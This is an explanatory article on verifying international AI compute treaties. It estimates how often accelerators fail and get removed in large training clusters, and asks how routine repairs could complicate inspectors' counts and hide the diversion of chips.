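# Hardware failures, maintenance and chip replacement in treaty-monitored AI clusters

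## What is a treaty-monitored AI cluster, and why do broken chips matter to it?

A treaty-monitored AI cluster is a large group of AI chips, usually in one data center, that a government has promised other governments to let outsiders inspect. The outsiders may count the chips and check how the owner uses them. The idea comes from arms control. If states agreed to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Chips are good to check because they are expensive and specialized, and because the largest training runs need thousands of them. No such cluster exists yet, though several research groups have published designs since 2023.

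The operator is the company or agency that runs the cluster. The host state is the treaty party whose territory contains the cluster, and the verifier is the international body or rival state that checks compliance. Compliance is hardest to check when the host state signs the limit but tells the operator to break it and helps hide the result.

Counting the hardware is difficult mainly because it doesn't stay in place. Chips, memory and network parts fail every day in a large cluster. Technicians remove them, and replacements come in through the entrances that inspectors are supposed to monitor.

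### From chip to cluster

The AI chip is the processor that does the arithmetic. It sits on a module called an accelerator, which also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This memory is stacked in layers and packaged beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip in treaty proposals, has 80 gigabytes of HBM. A server often holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling and network cards. Servers stand in racks, and cables and switches join the racks into a cluster. Some newer machines, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 with its 72 accelerators, link the accelerators in a rack so closely that they work almost as a single computer.

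To replace one accelerator, a technician normally takes the whole server out of service, so one faulty accelerator can idle seven working ones.

Large training runs need so many accelerators partly because of memory. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 25 H100s. Training needs several times more room for its working data. The bigger reason is time. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese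 model released in late 2024, took about three times that much computation.

All later arithmetic uses a reference cluster of 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight. If its accelerators were H100s running at the same efficiency, the cluster would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take it about twelve days, while the sixteen chips would need two centuries.

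The accelerators have to work together to get that speed. In each training step, every group of accelerators processes its share of the data and works out how the weights should change. The groups then exchange their results over the network, and all of them start the next step from the same updated weights. Because no group can run far ahead of the others, a single faulty part can stall a job spread over thousands of accelerators, which gives the operator a strong reason to get it fixed quickly.

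### What monitoring would look like

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides what an AI agreement needs into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. The fullest public draft covering all three is by Scher and colleagues of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A new Coalition Technical Body would verify compliance under a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each holding a veto. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

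The draft applies its chip controls to any "covered chip cluster", which it defines as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold, so they are not monitored, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under monitoring.

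Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly because of training speed. An owner with that many could reach the monitored level in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned one. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small, separate sets of chips. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce because the chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think even 16 will be challenging to enforce, although they accept that the verifier might one day have to go down to 8.

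Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility, meaning a data center that the host state has reported to the verifier and opened to monitoring. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register of its clusters listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their interconnects, and serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips, at home or abroad, would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility.

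The draft lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic inside the facility, along with controls built into the chips once these are good enough. The operator would declare what the chips were computing, and the verifier could rerun some of the work to check. In discussing precedents, the draft mentions that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals at nuclear sites to show whether someone has opened a container or a room. The draft also lets sensitive sites, such as military ones, substitute automated checks for some of the foreign inspectors' physical access. That may be a sensible concession to get a treaty signed, but it means fewer outside inspectors would see repairs.

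Other proposals share much of this structure but differ in emphasis. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches an AI-chip equivalent of the nuclear practice in which states declare their material and inspectors regularly check the accounts. It includes separate measures to catch chips on their way to undeclared locations, chips already running there, and tampering with chips at known sites. He estimates that the direct cost of inspections, including interruptions to the facilities, would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. This is encouraging, but the estimate is rough and assumes methods for checking hardware that still need development.

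Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on larger-scale use, involving thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of checking that work largely independently: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They want the system to hold up against a state determined to cheat, but they say the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be designed. Those enclosures will also have to allow for repairs, since a technician must open one to replace an accelerator. The other main proposal from 2025 is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford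 Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Scher and colleagues cite it in support of their plan to locate chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more recent design that leaves individual chips alone. It would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could reveal undeclared computing inside the building, but it would not track an accelerator removed from the building, because an unplugged accelerator sends no traffic. Inspectors would still need to check the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot run continuously, which leaves repairs between inspections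 unobserved.

No treaty of this kind is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for notifying each other of incidents. In Shenzhen that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, and another meeting is due in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chip inspections look a long way off, given that President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in a speech on the same trip (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates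 'AI For All'*, 2026).

### How repairs get in the way

Monitoring works best when the hardware stays in place. Once the verifier has counted the accelerators, the count holds for as long as nobody opens the racks. During a repair, someone opens a server, removes an accelerator, perhaps sends it off the site, and installs another with a different serial number, so the verifier can no longer rely on the old count. In a cluster that needs repairs every day, a register that the host state updates every 90 days would be wrong for most of the time between updates, even if nobody cheated.

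The danger is diversion, the secret removal of working or repairable chips from a declared facility or its supply chain. Chip failures make good cover for diversion because there is a legitimate reason to remove failed chips, and it is the operator, the party under inspection, who reports the failures. Each removal also justifies a replacement, so the facility can still hold exactly 100,000 accelerators while the number of working accelerators in the country grows, and a simple count at the facility would not detect the increase.

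Small losses of chips could matter a great deal under limits as low as those in the MIRI draft. The table scales the draft's two-year estimate for 16 H100s to larger numbers of chips and includes the draft's judgment of how hard a data center of each size would be to find.

| H100s diverted | Share of the reference cluster | Time to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
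|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016% | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 10% | About 28 hours | Likely relatively easy |

The middle rows are worrying because an operator who diverted one accelerator in a hundred could break the draft's main limit in under two weeks, from a site that intelligence agencies might not find. The times are rough, since they assume that all the diverted accelerators work, that they are properly networked, and that a thousand of them run as efficiently as sixteen. How long it would take to collect a thousand this way depends on how often accelerators fail. If a treaty covered only thousands of chips running for months, which is the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind, a cheat would need to divert far more, and the verifier could accept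 a less exact account of repairs.

Experience with nuclear verification gives some reason to worry about hidden sites. Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, but that an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programs involved all became known or ended before they produced a weapon. With AI, a declared facility could itself supply the chips for an undeclared one.

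So the verifier can mistakenly let working chips leave as scrap. The MIRI draft guards against this by treating broken chips as functional until the verifier has certified their destruction. But a verifier can also delay repairs until the operator loses a useful amount of computing, and the draft seems to handle this problem less well. Read literally, it requires 14 days' notice for any planned transfer, including sending a faulty accelerator back to its maker and bringing in a new one. Operators can't predict breakdowns, so they could give notice only after a chip had failed. The draft makes an exception for emergency transfers on safety or security grounds, but an ordinary accelerator failure would hardly qualify. It also presumes approval for transfers between parties, but the notice period still applies.

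A faulty accelerator can sit in a locked store until it leaves the facility, so that wait need not disrupt much work. The wait for its replacement is more disruptive, because it can leave the whole server idle unless a spare is already inside the facility. A server that is idle for 14 days loses 112 accelerator-days of work, 98 of them from accelerators that have no fault. If 100 servers in the reference cluster were waiting at any one time, 800 accelerators would be idle, or 0.8 percent of the total. Bad records could idle far more, since the draft also requires an operator to switch hardware off whenever the verifier cannot get sufficient assurance about its use.

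Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A verifier that examined every removed accelerator for weeks would let few working ones through, but it would need a lot of staff and storage and would delay the operator's warranty returns. Accepting the operator's word would avoid the delay, but the verifier might lose track of a thousand accelerators without noticing. States are unlikely to leave this choice to the inspectors. Baker lists effectiveness, the protection of commercial secrets, and limits on cost and disruption among the pressures that shaped nuclear verification talks, and all of them apply to the replacement of a faulty accelerator.

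## How often does hardware fail in large AI clusters?

The best public data suggest that a training job on 100,000 accelerators is interrupted every 18 to 50 minutes. Hardware causes most of these interruptions. Far fewer of them end with a technician removing an accelerator, because restarting the job on the same machines is often enough. A verifier would care most about accelerators removed from their servers because someone judged them faulty, but no operator seems to have published a count of these removals. The verifier would therefore have to estimate removals from interruptions, which companies report because lost training time is expensive.

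### What Meta has measured

The most detailed recent count comes from Meta. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip in nearly all the accelerators in these studies). The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. They attribute 78 percent of the 678 interruptions in their breakdown to hardware.

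| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (parts on a server's internal connections, including drives and GPUs) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
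| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

GPU compute faults used to be the most common cause of failure. They fell to fourth place after Meta worked on specific failure modes and started aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which left memory as the leading cause. PCIe problems were negligible in the previous version of the job but became the second most common cause, partly because a firmware bug was locking solid-state drives into read-only mode. If a treaty's text defined today's failure rates as normal, a single firmware bug or fix could therefore make it out of date.

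The 78 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. The rows that clearly describe hardware add up to 443 interruptions, or 65 percent, so Salpekar and colleagues must have also counted some of the timeouts, reboots or operating-system faults as hardware failures, but they don't show which. They say the operating-system faults may have come from either hardware or software, and that rebooting the server usually cleared them.

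Salpekar and colleagues also say that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, which doesn't match their measured rate. If each server holds eight GPUs, which they don't state, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers, as in the reference cluster. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, those servers would have 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes would be 80 a day, nearly three times as many.

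They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one passage and production data in another, and they don't explain the gap. Their 100,000-GPU cluster may really fail more often than the 50-minute figure implies, because it spans several buildings, so its traffic crosses more switches and optical links, and because a newly built cluster may still have early defects. But the 18-minute figure could also come from an older projection. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites earlier work that projected 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs, and scaling that to 100,000 gives almost exactly 18 minutes. The 50-minute figure deserves more weight because it extends a measured rate, though it assumes that failures grow only in proportion to the number of servers. The two figures together give a reasonable range.

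### How other clusters compare

Most papers on this subject cite Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, from 2024, which used 16,384 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. According to 3dtested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, GPU failures caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, including faults in NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' HBM3 memory caused another 72. Only two CPUs failed. The article gives the 148 as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) puts the hardware share of the Llama 3 interruptions at 78 percent, the same as in Meta's newer job.

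The Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs per server, had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The newer job's rate was 2.3, about 40 percent lower, which fits Meta's statement that it fixed its worst GPU problems.

These numbers tend to change as later papers cite them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that Meta saw a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Over 54 days, that rate gives 466 failures, which is the count of all interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Hardware failures alone came roughly every four hours, so an inspector who relied on the published figure would expect over 40 percent more of them than actually occurred.

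Much less failure data is available for newer hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators in 63 servers, which trained a Korean language model in late 2025. Over 55 days the cluster had 17 failures: five in NVLink, two memory errors, two GPUs that dropped off their server's internal connection, one GPU whose control processor stopped responding, two unreachable servers, and five others such as slow performance. That is 4.9 failures per 1,000 servers per day, twice Meta's recent rate. However, only ten of the failures were clearly in GPUs, which is too few to conclude that B200s fail more often than H100s, because chance alone could have halved or nearly doubled the count.

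IBM's figure, which is closer to a measure of actual repairs, is that 2 to 5 percent of servers have a hardware failure each month, as cited in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *ReviveMoE* also cites a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours on a 1,024-GPU cluster. That would be about 24 failures per 1,000 servers a day, ten times the rate Meta reports. It is hard to give this number much weight without knowing what its source counted as a failure. The table puts the other rates on a common scale. All conversions assume eight GPUs per server.

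| Source | What it counts | Rate per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, as cited by Li and colleagues | Servers with a hardware failure | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of one job | 2.3 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions of one job | 3.8 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | Failures of all kinds | 4.9 |
| Projection for 131,072 GPUs, as cited by Kim and colleagues | Failures of one job | 6.4 |

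The highest rate is about ten times the lowest. Part of the difference must come from definitions, since a server that fails three times in a month counts once in IBM's figure and three times in the others.

Network parts fail less often than GPUs. Borrill reports that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month at Alibaba, as do 0.051 percent of the switches. If every accelerator in the reference cluster had one such link, as in Lablup's machines, about 57 links would fail each month, or two a day. A cluster with 2,000 of these switches would lose one a month. In Meta's table, switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of interruptions, which would similarly be one or two a day at 100,000 accelerators.

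Alibaba's measured failure rate implies that a network link lasts nearly 150 years on average. Some papers suggest far more frequent failures. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would fail within half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, but the five-year figure is illustrative.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) deserves particular attention because it is the top cause of failure in Meta's data and each generation of accelerators carries more of it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Another version of the study, covering 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs and 11.7 million GPU-hours, found that the average time between memory errors was 3.2 times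 shorter on an H100 than on its predecessor, the A100. It also found that the H100 had improved significantly in other respects.

Memory size explains much of the difference in memory errors between the H100s and the A100s. Kim and colleagues point out that the H100s had 96 gigabytes of HBM each and the A100s had 40. With 2.4 times as much memory, an H100 should have about 2.4 times as many memory errors. If that pattern holds, accelerators with 192 gigabytes, like the B200, will have even more. It is less clear whether they will need replacing more often, because these studies count logged errors rather than replacements. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) also counts logged errors, using data from 10,693 A100s at three supercomputers.

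No failure rates from production clusters of rack-scale machines seem to be public. These machines are also built differently from eight-accelerator servers. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs sit in 18 trays of four. Each GPU has an NVLink connection to each of 18 switch chips, which makes 1,296 links per rack. NVLink faults were the largest category in Lablup's small sample, so a verifier shouldn't assume that failure rates from older servers apply to these racks.

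Borrill gives an availability of 99.98 percent for the TPUv4, one of Google's own AI chips, or about 105 minutes of downtime a year. Availability depends on how quickly the operator gets a system working again, so it is weak evidence of how many chips Google had to replace.

### Why an interruption is not a removal

Kim and colleagues distinguish failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require someone to reset, repair or replace it. Memory errors can be either kind. When an H100 detects an uncorrectable memory error, it can kill only the process using the bad memory, block further use of that memory, and keep running. The training job stops, but a new process can start on the same GPU immediately.

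Wan and colleagues found that restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 ByteDance jobs, each using at least 9,600 GPUs. Kim and colleagues cite a 256-GPU study in which restarts could resolve 73 percent. The two systems probably had different mixtures of faults. Both percentages include software failures, so it would be wrong to subtract them from a count of hardware interruptions.

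ByteDance's procedure can remove a machine from a job without anyone knowing what is wrong with it. Software checks the machines every few seconds and immediately removes any with an obvious fault, such as a missing GPU. If something goes wrong but no machine has an obvious fault, the software stops the job and tests the GPUs and their connections. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code, in case an engineer introduced a bug. Removing machines after the early checks resolved 32.5 percent of failures, and going back to older code resolved 9.2 percent.

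Speed matters more than accuracy when isolating a faulty machine, because thousands of GPUs sit idle in the meantime. When Wan and colleagues can't quickly find the faulty machine, they deliberately exclude a whole group of machines from the job. In one case the software excluded six machines, and several days of testing found defective GPUs in two of them. The other four were excluded because they had been working closely with the faulty ones. A log of excluded machines will therefore list many healthy ones, and an entry in it doesn't mean that anyone physically took a GPU out of a server.

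Lablup's ten GPU failures may also not have led to the removal of any GPUs. Nvidia's software gives each GPU fault a numeric code, and Nvidia recommends a remedy for each code. Nvidia's remedy was to reset the GPU for six of the failures, reboot the server for two, and restart the program for two. It did not recommend replacement for any of them, though an operator would presumably eventually replace a GPU that kept failing after resets.

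Each GPU in the Delta supercomputer has spare rows of memory and substitutes one when a row goes bad. The substitution fails once the spares for that part of the memory run out. Delta's engineers watch for these failures and replace GPUs that report them repeatedly, so one removal may follow a long series of errors. A long outage doesn't always mean that hardware is broken. One fault in a GPU's control processor kept a Delta server out of use for 23 hours, and a reboot fixed it.

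Optical links also often "flap", dropping out briefly and coming back. An industry projection that Borrill reproduces assumes one flap per 300,000 hours for each optical part and one permanent failure per 10 million hours, or about 33 flaps for every part that needs replacing.

All of this suggests that removals are rarer than interruptions, but removals can also outnumber interruptions. A training job stops only when a fault hits a part it is using, so training logs do not include accelerators that fail in testing, while idle, or while serving customers. An operator can also reduce interruptions by removing suspect hardware sooner. Meta credits part of its improvement to this, so its removals could have risen while its interruptions fell.

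### When a chip computes wrongly without an alarm

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Few failures are of this kind, but they are hard for a verifier to handle because evidence of the fault can be slow to gather and difficult to reproduce.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) traces lasting faults to three sources: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear as the chip ages. Some of these defects corrupt every calculation that uses the affected circuit. Others slow a circuit slightly, so that it gives wrong answers only at certain temperatures or voltages, or under certain workloads. Training stresses the hardware enough to expose defects that a factory stress test would likely miss, and the same chip can then show no fault on the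 test bench.

Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated that it had one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. Each bad server stopped the job about five times on average before engineers caught it. Some of the investigations took days. In one, engineers found that the values of 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They worked out which server held those parameters and then tested it.

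Engineers usually find a faulty machine by repeating the same work and comparing the results. Meta built a tool that makes training on a single server fully repeatable, so any difference between two runs reveals a fault. ByteDance reruns a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. In an example from Wan and colleagues, one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The first round splits them into six groups of four neighbors, and the group with machines 12 to 15 shows the fault. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 shows the fault. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups. This works well if the fault appears in both rounds, but intermittent faults take longer to find. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find its faulty machines.

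An operator who pulls a GPU for this reason may have no error code to show an inspector, and the GPU may start up normally and pass standard tests. Broken HBM can also make a program try to use memory improperly and crash, but so can bad code. Wan and colleagues investigated 62 such crashes in one month of ByteDance's large jobs and attributed 21 to the infrastructure and 41 to the users' own code.

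Slow hardware raises the same difficulty. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded two servers because training ran slower on them. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of all exclusions, and Lablup says exclusions reflect a mix of confirmed faults, poor performance and precaution. Yet slowness often isn't caused by a defect. Lablup cites a study of production training in which slow workers affected 42.5 percent of jobs, mainly because the software had divided the work unevenly.

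Whether an accelerator has "failed" is therefore partly a judgment about whether it is worth keeping in a particular job. A company running 32,000 GPUs in lockstep has good reason to reject one that makes an error every few days, but that GPU might still be useful to someone else. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 small training runs. Training usually survived low error rates, although errors in certain circuits and number formats could ruin a run even at moderate rates. Even if an operator had an honest reason to remove an accelerator, a verifier can't assume that it is worthless.

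### Estimates for the reference cluster

There is no published count of accelerator removals for the reference cluster, so the estimate below is based on GPU-related interruptions, assuming that each one leads to the removal of one accelerator.

For the low end, Meta's newer job had 155 interruptions from HBM, 50 from GPU compute, eight from the GPU's on-chip memory and one from its cooling contact or sensors. Together that is 214 out of 678, or 31.6 percent. With eight accelerators to a server:

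2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day × 365 days ÷ 8,000 accelerators × 31.6% ≈ 3.3% per accelerator per year

For the high end, Llama 3 had 148 GPU failures and 72 HBM failures in 54 days:

220 failures ÷ (16,384 accelerators × 54/365 years) ≈ 9.1% per accelerator per year

Using the article's percentages instead of its counts would lower the second figure to about 8 percent. The rounded range is 3 to 9 percent a year.

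| Reference cluster | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All interruptions | 29 a day | 80 a day |
| Hardware interruptions (78% of the total) | 22 a day | 62 a day |
| Removals, using GPU-related interruptions as a stand-in | 8 a day | 25 a day |
| Removals over a year | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The high figures in the first two rows come from Meta's claim of one failure every 18 minutes, and the high figure for removals comes from Llama 3. The two sources happen to agree, because if 31.6 percent of 80 daily interruptions were GPU-related, there would also be 25 a day. IBM's rate provides a partial check. If 2 to 5 percent of 12,500 servers had a hardware failure each month, 8 to 21 servers would fail a day. IBM's figure includes faults in parts other than accelerators, so it doesn't confirm the estimate, but it suggests that the order of magnitude is right.

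The 22 to 62 hardware interruptions are best treated as an upper bound on repairs that require a technician to touch the machine, because many interruptions will need only a restart and several may come from one bad part. This bound covers only faults that stop a training job. Broken fans and power supplies that have a backup, and parts that fail in storage or testing, would add to the total.

The estimate of removals could be too high or too low. If restarts cured 73 percent of the GPU-related interruptions, as in the 256-GPU study, the low end would fall to about two removals a day. The estimate could also be too low, because some of Meta's PCIe faults, and presumably some of its silent corruption, were in GPUs. Counting both categories in full, and using the 18-minute figure, would give 44 a day. Neither extreme seems likely, but a treaty's designers would be wise to plan for both.

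The rate will also vary over time. Early defects and later wear should both raise it, so operators may remove more accelerators from a new or old cluster than from one in the middle of its life. A bad production batch or a firmware bug could keep removals unusually high for weeks without any cheating. Even if the average held steady at 25 a day, chance alone would commonly produce daily counts anywhere from 15 to 35.

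At these rates, an honest operator of the reference cluster would take between 40 days and four months to remove its first thousand accelerators. A thousand working H100s could reach the training limit in the MIRI draft in about 12 days, so the verifier would need a reliable way to tell how many of the removed accelerators still worked.

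## What happens to a failed part today?

A faulty accelerator usually goes back to its vendor, which sends a different one in exchange. Before that, software takes the accelerator's server out of use and tests it for hours, and a technician may try several repairs before one works. The accelerator can pass through four or five companies along the way, and the process wasn't designed to help an outsider count accelerators.

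The most detailed public account is Google's *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that chooses repairs for broken machines. Google has run the software for six months in more than 50 AI clusters.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a server starts making memory errors. Monitoring software may detect them in the server's logs, or the accelerator may fail a quick test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the training of an open language model, gives a simple example. Before a job starts, the cluster's software has the GPUs multiply two arrays of numbers. If the multiplication fails, the software stops giving that server work and flags it for repair. Users can flag servers too, so an accelerator can enter the repair process just because somebody suspects it is faulty.

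The training job then restarts on other servers. In an example from *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster failures from the University of British Columbia and Meta (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a job needs 4,096 servers and starts with 16 more on standby. A standby can take the faulty server's place, so the job doesn't have to wait for the repair.

Automated repair normally comes first because it is fast and needs no staff. It may be just a reboot or a power cycle, the first two remedies in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Servers that software can't fix go on to manual repair, which is slower but more thorough. The simulator's defaults are two hours for an automated repair and two days for a manual one, but Pattabiraman and colleagues call these values hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how long repairs take at Meta.

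At Google, a faulty machine goes through many hours of stress tests. If it passes, it returns to service. If it fails, software uses the test results and a map of how the machine's parts connect to estimate which part is at fault. An H100 machine has over 100 field-replaceable units (parts that a technician can swap on site), including accelerators, cables, fans, memory modules and power supplies.

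The software then chooses a repair. For a suspected CPU fault, the technician first reseats the CPU (takes it out and puts it back in). If the machine fails its tests again, the technician replaces the CPU, then the motherboard if that doesn't work. Google repeats the testing, diagnosis and repair until the machine passes. If the attempts exceed a set limit, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

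The technician may know very little about the machine's history. At Nscale, a company that rents out AI computing, the repair ticket gives the data hall, rack, slot and required action, according to *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* (Ahner, 2026). Nscale also keeps a permanent record of every repair to each server, which would be useful to a verifier. But the article is promotional and gives no figures.

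In a cloud data center, the people running the training job may never see the faulty machine. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where repairs used to take several days because staff passed each case between teams. Software now files the ticket, and Azure's systems withdraw the physical machine and move the work to a healthy one. The customer wouldn't have the repair records, so a verifier would have to get them from the cloud provider.

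A repaired server has to pass another test before it returns to service. The *Beam Model Technical Report* requires 2 to 2.5 hours of stress testing of the GPUs, CPU and connections, while Nvidia recommends a test of about 20 minutes after servicing its DGX servers. Either test could easily miss an intermittent fault.

Good data on the total time out of service are scarce. Wen and colleagues report percentage changes in repair time rather than hours, though they say the wait for a technician is longer than the testing, which takes many hours. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) provides an indirect measure from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs tracked for 160 days. On average, 3.83 percent of the cluster's eight-GPU servers were faulty at any time, and the share was above 7.22 percent in the worst one percent of readings.

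With the same average share of servers out of service, the reference cluster would have about 480 down, containing 3,800 accelerators. If it also had 22 to 62 hardware interruptions a day, and each one took a server out, a failed server would be out for one to three weeks on average. This estimate is rough because it combines failure rates from one set of clusters with downtime from another. The smaller cluster may have had more failures and faster repairs.

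### How often the diagnosis is wrong

Mistaken diagnoses matter to a verifier because they lead even honest operators to remove working accelerators from servers. These mistakes are most common on new hardware. When Nvidia's H200 became generally available, Google's hand-written rules diagnosed only 59.6 percent of cases correctly, and HardwareDx diagnosed 72.2 percent correctly. Four months later, HardwareDx was correct in 94.2 percent of cases. Operators may therefore remove working parts most often when a cluster is new.

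HardwareDx is probably close to the best operators can do now. Over 95 percent of the parts it labels faulty are faulty according to experts' labels. If one removal in 20 were a mistake, the reference cluster's 3,000 to 9,000 removals a year would include 150 to 450 working accelerators. This is only an illustration, because the 95 percent figure covers every kind of part, and technicians often reseat a part before replacing it.

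Some symptoms point to the wrong part. When one GPU goes missing from a machine, that GPU is usually at fault. When several go missing together, HardwareDx recommends repairing the PCIe parts that connect them in 76.3 percent of cases and the GPUs in only 8.5 percent. The rest of its recommendations are for software or the backplane, the board that the GPUs plug into. An operator who replaced every missing GPU would often be removing good ones. These are percentages of the software's recommendations, not of the faults that technicians eventually found.

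Faults can also occur together. Some of Google's machines had both memory-module errors and slow PCIe connections, and the old rules called for repairs to both. The memory module turned out to be the cause, so the PCIe repairs were unnecessary.

Wen and colleagues also tested the software on 941 past repairs, chosen to be harder and more varied than usual. They checked whether each system recommended the actions taken just before the machine finally passed. The existing system did so in 56 percent of cases, and a version of HardwareDx in 63 percent. Some of those final actions were probably unnecessary, so the true rates could be higher.

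In live use, HardwareDx cut average repair time by 18.3 percent on H100 machines and 16.1 percent on Google's TPU chips. The H100 result comes from 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 points, so the real saving could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 percent. The TPU result is more certain because it comes from 2,567 repairs. The share of cases the software could diagnose automatically rose to 93.9 percent for H100s and 82.8 percent for TPUs, with people still needed to diagnose the rest.

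If a technician reseats several parts at once and the machine recovers, the repair record can't show which part was at fault. Google's repair history also contains some actions that staff recorded wrongly. An inspector who found a mismatch between the log and the hardware would need to allow for such ordinary mistakes.

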